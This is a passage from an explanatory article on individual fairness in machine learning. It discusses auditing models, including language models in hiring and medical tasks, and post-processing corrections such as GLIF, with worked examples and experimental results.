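The search is another weak point. In the Adult experiment, the auditors could reject the unfair models only after enough search steps, so Maity and colleagues recommend running the search for as long as the computing budget allows. More steps do not help if the gradients are uninformative. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so the search would not move and the ratio would stay at 1, however unfair the tree was. The auditor also needs access to the model's gradients, so the test is most suitable for internal investigators.

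Maity and colleagues prove that an error of size δ in the metric changes the ratio by at most a constant times √δ. With n audited cases, random variation in the average ratio shrinks like 1/√n, so this bound guarantees that the metric's error is negligible only if δ shrinks faster than 1/n. Ordinary estimation from n cases leaves an error of about 1/√n, which is far too large. To meet the condition, an auditor with 400 cases would need to learn the metric from many more than 160,000 others. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the bound covers the worst case and the real effect may be much smaller.

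The Adult experiment did not meet the condition. The researchers learned the metric from the same test data they used for the audit, but their argument about shrinking error assumes a separate dataset. Reusing the data also makes the ratios depend on one another, which the 5% guarantee does not allow for. Splitting the data would remove the dependence but would not make the metric accurate enough for the theorem.

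Maity and colleagues simulated people with one sensitive and one relevant coordinate, and tested logistic regressions with many combinations of weights. With the correct metric, the test rejected models with a large weight on the sensitive coordinate, whatever their weight on the relevant one, but it accepted sensitive weights up to about 1.5. When they rotated the direction that the metric ignores by 5 and 10 degrees, the test began to reject models because they relied heavily on the relevant coordinate, although it still identified a sensitive weight of zero as fair. A wrong metric can therefore make the test wrongly reject a model, and the 5% guarantee does not cover this error because it takes the metric as given.

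### Auditing from outputs alone

Outside auditors usually see only a model's outputs, and several older tools search for violations of individual fairness under this restriction. According to *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), THEMIS generates random test cases, and AEQUITAS adds a second phase to find discriminatory cases more efficiently. Some of the newest work on auditing with few queries, including *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) and *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), concerns group fairness instead.

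For language models, auditors have mostly gone back to the correspondence study. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real job postings. They used 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of black names.

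These gaps are group averages, so a model could have no gap and still give many people a different answer because of their name. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the black name in 443. The gap depends on the difference between these numbers, but individual fairness concerns their sum, 1,396 pairs or 5.8% of the total. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse by that measure, giving different answers for 15.2% of pairs.

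In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) report a similar case. Four language models summarised résumés under eight names suggesting different races and genders, and two of the models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, then scored the applicants. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the sentence of Gemma's summary that evaluated the applicant, no group had a significant advantage. Yet in 14.0% of cases the name alone changed an applicant's score by at least two points on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.4% when GPT-4o-mini read the résumé itself. With the full summary, which a recruiter would be more likely to see, the figure was 5.9%.

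A changed answer may also have little to do with race or gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, the model changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice, using paraphrases that changed about as many words as the original edits. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none of those involved gender. But with 100 patient descriptions, the reanalysis could have missed small effects.

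The method can detect bias. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. An auditor needs the model's next-word probabilities to see the shift in log-odds, and some companies do not provide them.

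A paraphrase baseline helps show whether gender caused a change, which matters in a discrimination case. But a model can still violate individual fairness if the wording caused the change, because individual fairness applies whatever the cause of the difference. For example, a patient whose diagnosis depends on how a sentence is worded has also been treated arbitrarily.

Open-ended answers are harder to audit because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect many answers to the original prompt and many to an altered one, and turn each into an embedding. They compare how similar the original answers are to one another with how similar they are to the answers from the altered prompt. Then they shuffle the answers between the two prompts many times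 to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. The test needs only the model's outputs and controls false alarms, but it shows only whether the answers differ, not by how much. With enough samples, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so an auditor must also look at the size of the effect.

Running a model twice on the same résumé can also be an inexpensive way to spot unstable answers. Nghiem and colleagues found that when a new name greatly changed the evaluative sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also changed it greatly in 72% to 88% of cases. An employer could therefore find many of the unstable cases by running each résumé twice and having a person review those with large differences, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

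## How can a finished model be corrected without retraining it?

An employer whose model fails an audit could retrain it with SenSR or SenSeI, but retraining takes computing power and access to the model's parameters. In *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, Petersen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) instead adjust the model's scores without changing the model. Their method, Graph Laplacian Individual Fairness (GLIF), needs only the scores and a similarity graph, a network whose nodes are people and whose weighted links join those the model should treat alike.

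### Building the graph

With a fair metric d_x, the link between persons i and j has the weight

W_ij = exp(−θ · d_x(i, j)²) if d_x(i, j) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold τ is the largest distance at which two people count as comparable, and θ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Petersen and colleagues used θ = 0.0001. On one of their datasets, where τ was 16, even the weakest link had a weight of 0.97. Two people in their graphs were therefore either linked at nearly full weight or not linked at all, so τ mattered much more than θ.

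Human labels can replace the metric. A pair gets weight 1 if an annotator calls the two people comparable and 0 if not. This avoids learning a matrix Σ, but 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, which is too many to label by hand. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses this problem for models that learn from graphs. It extends the known similarities to more pairs.

### Smoothing the scores

Let ŷ be the list of original scores and f the list of corrected ones. GLIF picks the f that minimises

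‖f − ŷ‖² + λ fᵀLf.

The first term is the total squared change to the scores. In the second, L is a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which has nothing to do with the constant L in the fairness rule. In its simplest version L = D − W, where the diagonal matrix D holds each person's total link weight. Then fᵀLf adds up W_ij(f_i − f_j)² over all pairs, so it is large when strongly linked people have different scores. The user chooses λ, which sets how much those differences count. When L is symmetric, the solution is

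f = (I + λL)⁻¹ŷ.

Suppose two job applicants are joined by a link of weight 1 and have original scores of 1 and 0. Their corrected scores are 0.67 and 0.33 with λ = 1, and 0.52 and 0.48 with λ = 10. A third applicant with no links keeps the original score whatever λ is.

The favoured applicant loses exactly as much as the other gains, because a correction with L = D − W never changes the total score of a linked group. The two applicants may still get opposite decisions, since their scores of 0.52 and 0.48 fall on either side of a 0.5 cut-off.

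In larger groups, the corrected scores tend to follow the majority. In an example from Petersen and colleagues, a model shows an advertisement for a Python job to Charlie and Dave but not to Alice, although all three know Python. If the original scores are 1, 1 and 0 and all three links have weight 1, GLIF with λ = 10 changes the scores to 0.68, 0.68 and 0.65, so with a cut-off of 0.5 Alice sees the advertisement too. But if the model had chosen only Charlie, the corrected scores would be 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32, and nobody would see it. GLIF brings the scores of comparable people closer together without any information about which score was right.

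### Large batches and new cases

Computing the solution directly takes on the order of n³ steps for n people. For large batches, Petersen and colleagues update one person at a time:

f_i ← (ŷ_i + λ Σ_j W_ij f_j) / (1 + λ Σ_j W_ij),

where the sums run over everyone else. This is a weighted average of the person's original score and the current scores of their neighbours. In the two-person example with λ = 1, the first pass gives 0.5 and 0.25, the second gives 0.63 and 0.31, and the scores approach 0.67 and 0.33. Ten passes were enough in the experiments. On a desktop computer, using a single thread, they took 76 minutes for 78,686 biographies and 3.4 hours for about 236,000 comments.

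Correcting a new person's score takes only one step of the same formula, with everyone else's corrected score held fixed. The corrected scores then depend on the order in which people arrive. The applicant with a score of 1 ends up with 1 and the other with 0.5 if the first applicant arrives before the other, but they end up with 0.5 and 0, respectively, if the order is reversed.

### Why not enforce the rule for every pair?

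A more literal approach changes the scores as little as possible while making every pair in the batch satisfy the rule of Dwork and colleagues. Petersen and colleagues compared this with GLIF on a small task in which a neural network rates words as positive or negative. The test set had 663 words and 94 names, 49 typical of white Americans and 45 of African Americans. A fair model should rate all the names about the same. The fair metric excluded differences along the 50 directions in which a separate list of baby names varied most.

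These 757 items form 286,146 pairs, each with its own constraint. The all-pairs method took 7 minutes, while GLIF took less than a tenth of a second. At the same accuracy, GLIF gave the names more uniform scores and left a smaller racial gap.

To find out why, Petersen and colleagues took a version of the all-pairs method that was strict enough to reduce accuracy to 89.4%, and counted how many of its constraints GLIF broke at 95% accuracy. GLIF broke many, almost all of them between pairs at a fair distance of 6 or more, and none between two names. Limiting the gap between the model's outputs for a compliment and an insult makes it less accurate without making its treatment of names fairer. The task suits GLIF, though, because a metric built from names puts other names close together.

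The goal of GLIF is local individual fairness, which applies the rule only to pairs within some small fair distance ε. Suppose ε = 1 and the rule allows a score difference of 0.1 per unit of distance. The scores of two applicants at distance 1 may differ by at most 0.1, but two applicants at distance 1.1 may get scores of 0 and 1.

How much protection this gives up depends on whether other people fall between the two applicants. If a third applicant is halfway between them, each half of the gap allows a difference of 0.055, so the outer two's scores can differ by at most 0.11, as under the original rule. People in a sparse part of the data have fewer such neighbours and lose more protection. The formal definition also averages over people, so a model can satisfy it and still treat a few of them erratically. GLIF penalises differences but does not forbid them, as the scores of 0.67 and 0.33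 show.

### What the penalty measures in the limit

Petersen and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the penalty to local individual fairness. As the number of people grows and the links concentrate on ever closer pairs, fᵀLf, suitably scaled, approaches an average of the squared rate at which scores change per unit of fair distance. A large λ therefore discourages abrupt changes in score between nearly identical people.

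With L = D − W, crowded regions of the data count more in this average. A second version, GLIF-NRW, uses a normalised random walk Laplacian, which rescales the links so that all regions count equally. This could matter for a minority whose members have few close neighbours. In the word task, GLIF made the outputs for names more uniform overall, while GLIF-NRW left the smaller racial gap. These results fit the theorem.

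However, the theorem does not cover the metrics in the experiments. Its limit contains the inverse of Σ, and a matrix such as FACE's, which gives some directions zero weight, has no inverse. The published proof covers ordinary distance in full and extends to other metrics only if every direction has some positive weight. The intuition still holds. If Σ = diag(1, 0.01), its inverse is diag(1, 100), which penalizes a slope along the sensitive direction 100 times as heavily as the same slope along the skill direction. As the sensitive weight falls towards 0, this penalty grows without limit.

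The theory also requires unrealistic sample sizes. For GLIF-NRW, the proof needs nσ^(d+4)/log(1/σ) to grow without limit, where n is the number of people, d is the number of features and σ is the distance over which link weights fall off. With the 300-dimensional embeddings used in the word task, halving σ would take more than 10^91 times as many people. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem is still better evidence of what the penalty is meant to achieve than of how it behaves on real data.

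### Biographies and toxic comments

The two larger experiments used classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In Bios, the classifier reads a short biography and predicts which of 28 occupations the person has. In Toxicity, it flags abusive online comments. Prediction consistency is the share of test cases whose prediction stays the same when names, pronouns or identity words are swapped. A Toxicity comment counts as consistent only if the prediction is the same for all 50 identity words, such as "gay", "muslim" and "asian". The figures are averages over ten runs.

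| Method | Bios: consistency | Bios: balanced accuracy | Toxicity: consistency | Toxicity: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.614 | 0.809 |
| GLIF | 0.986 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.803 |
| GLIF-NRW | 0.988 | 0.834 | 0.844 | 0.803 |
| SenSeI | 0.977 | 0.843 | 0.773 | 0.791 |

On Toxicity, GLIF-NRW reduced the share of inconsistent comments from 38.6% to 15.6% and lost less than one point of accuracy. On Bios, it achieved higher consistency than SenSeI but lost more accuracy.

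These gains probably overstate what an employer or a website would see, because the test batches contained altered copies of the original texts, which real batches would not. GLIF smoothed each of the 39,343 biographies in the same batch as its gender-swapped copy, and about 97% of the Toxicity batch consisted of altered comments. GLIF had no information about which texts were copies, but the fair metric is designed to put a copy close to its original, so the graph would tend to link them. A harder test would correct the originals and the copies in separate batches and then compare them.

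SenSeI had no such help at test time, so the comparison is uneven. Petersen and colleagues also say that the two methods are not directly comparable, because SenSeI needs the model's parameters while GLIF needs a batch of unlabelled cases. On Bios, they built the fair metric from the fine-tuned BERT's embeddings. A firm that sees only a model's outputs would need embeddings from elsewhere, or human labels.

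### A score that depends on other people

Because GLIF works on a batch, an applicant's corrected score depends on who else applied. The same person could pass in one batch and fail in another, which would be hard to justify to them.

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, face the same difficulty with a related measure that compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. For single cases, they suggest linking each new person to a fixed reference population. With GLIF, this would remove the effect of the batch and the order of arrival, but everyone's score would then depend on who was in the reference population. Zhao and Ng also point out that someone with no neighbours gets a perfect fairness score only because there is nobody to compare them with. Similarly, GLIF leaves the scores of unlinked people unchanged,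 however biased they are.

*CAFP* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need a batch. It runs the model on a person's real data and again with the protected attribute flipped, then averages the two predictions. If a man scores 0.7 and an otherwise identical woman scores 0.5, both get 0.6. The method is aimed at group fairness, but it also guarantees equal scores for people who differ only in that attribute. It doesn't correct for stand-ins for the attribute, such as a "husband" column, and the user must be able to query the model with altered inputs.

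Petersen and colleagues warn that enforcing a mathematical definition of fairness does not guarantee that users will find the result completely fair, because what fairness means in a particular problem is often hard to express exactly. They also say that local individual fairness is a reasonable choice in many applications, but that practitioners should check that it suits theirs.

### Using the penalty in training

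The same penalty can be added during training, which removes the need for a batch at decision time but requires retraining the model. Zhao and Ng tried this on the Adult income data. They counted a violation whenever a prediction was more than 0.005 away from the average of the person's neighbours. The penalty with L = D − W had an 18.0% violation rate and 73.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 19.4% and 71.0% for SenSeI and 50.0% and 76.7% for SenSR. The graphs used for training and for scoring were built the same way, which favours the graph-based penalty. The violation rate can also miss unfairness when differences between neighbours cancel out. For example, a person who scores 0.5 between neighbours at 0.1 and 0.9 doesn't count as a violation.

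*Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proves that the penalty can keep a model accurate when it moves to a new population, if the true relationship between features and outcomes is itself individually fair. For example, most attorneys in Bios are men, so an ordinary model may learn to rely on male pronouns and then do badly on women attorneys. SenSeI raised the accuracy for the lower-scoring gender in each occupation, averaged over occupations, from 77.9% to 80.2%.

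They also reversed the argument and trained models to make the embeddings of men's and women's biographies statistically alike. This requires data split by gender but no fair metric. However, their proof assumes that the relevant attributes are independent of gender. In Bios, most nurses are women, so the alignment could remove real information about occupation. In their tests, these models were less consistent than those trained with SenSeI.

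### The inFairness library

Many of these methods are available in inFairness, IBM's open-source library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework. It includes EXPLORE, SenSR, SenSeI, auditing tools based on SenSR and SenSeI, GLIF and a method for fair ranking. Version 0.2 added post-processing, and version 0.2.1 fixed bugs in the one-person-at-a-time update, according to IBM's *Releases* page. The two versions came out two days apart in August 2022, and the latest, 0.2.3, dates from April 2023, according to piwheels' *inFairness* page.

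The library appears to get little maintenance. In March 2025, RepositoryStats' *IBM / inFairness* page showed that the code had last changed about a year earlier, and in June 2026, pepy.tech's *infairness* page still listed 0.2.3 as the highest version. The pepy.tech page also counted about 2,600 downloads in 30 days, including automated ones.

### Correcting current language models

GLIF can smooth any numerical score, including a résumé rating from a current language model, but it can't smooth written advice, because paragraphs can't be averaged. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies post-processing to closed language models, but its goal is group fairness, not individual fairness. Work closer to individual fairness mostly changes how people prompt a model or check its answers.

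In *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025), Wang, Shen and colleagues paired each of 1,273 American medical exam questions with the most similar other question. They gave both to Qwen3-14B in one prompt and told it to treat similar cases similarly. Accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, but they did not report a measure of fairness. The pairing may not explain the whole gain, because the prompt also told the model to pick out the decisive clinical features, and a follow-up prompt told it to review conflicting answers. General text similarity is also a poor fair metric for medicine, because two nearly identical descriptions can differ in the one test result that decides the diagnosis.

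*Prompt Fairness* (2025) reports that language models answer equivalent prompts inconsistently, and that neutralising the prompts or taking a majority vote over several answers narrows the gaps between groups of users. However, voting cannot help if the model reliably gives one group a worse answer.

In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, Parziale and Palomba (2026) use several AI agents to check a response for unfairness and revise it before the user sees it. In a preliminary test, all eight combinations of models they tried eventually produced responses that met the fairness requirements. But a response can be unobjectionable on its own and still be worse than the one a comparable person would get, and detecting that would take a correspondence study.
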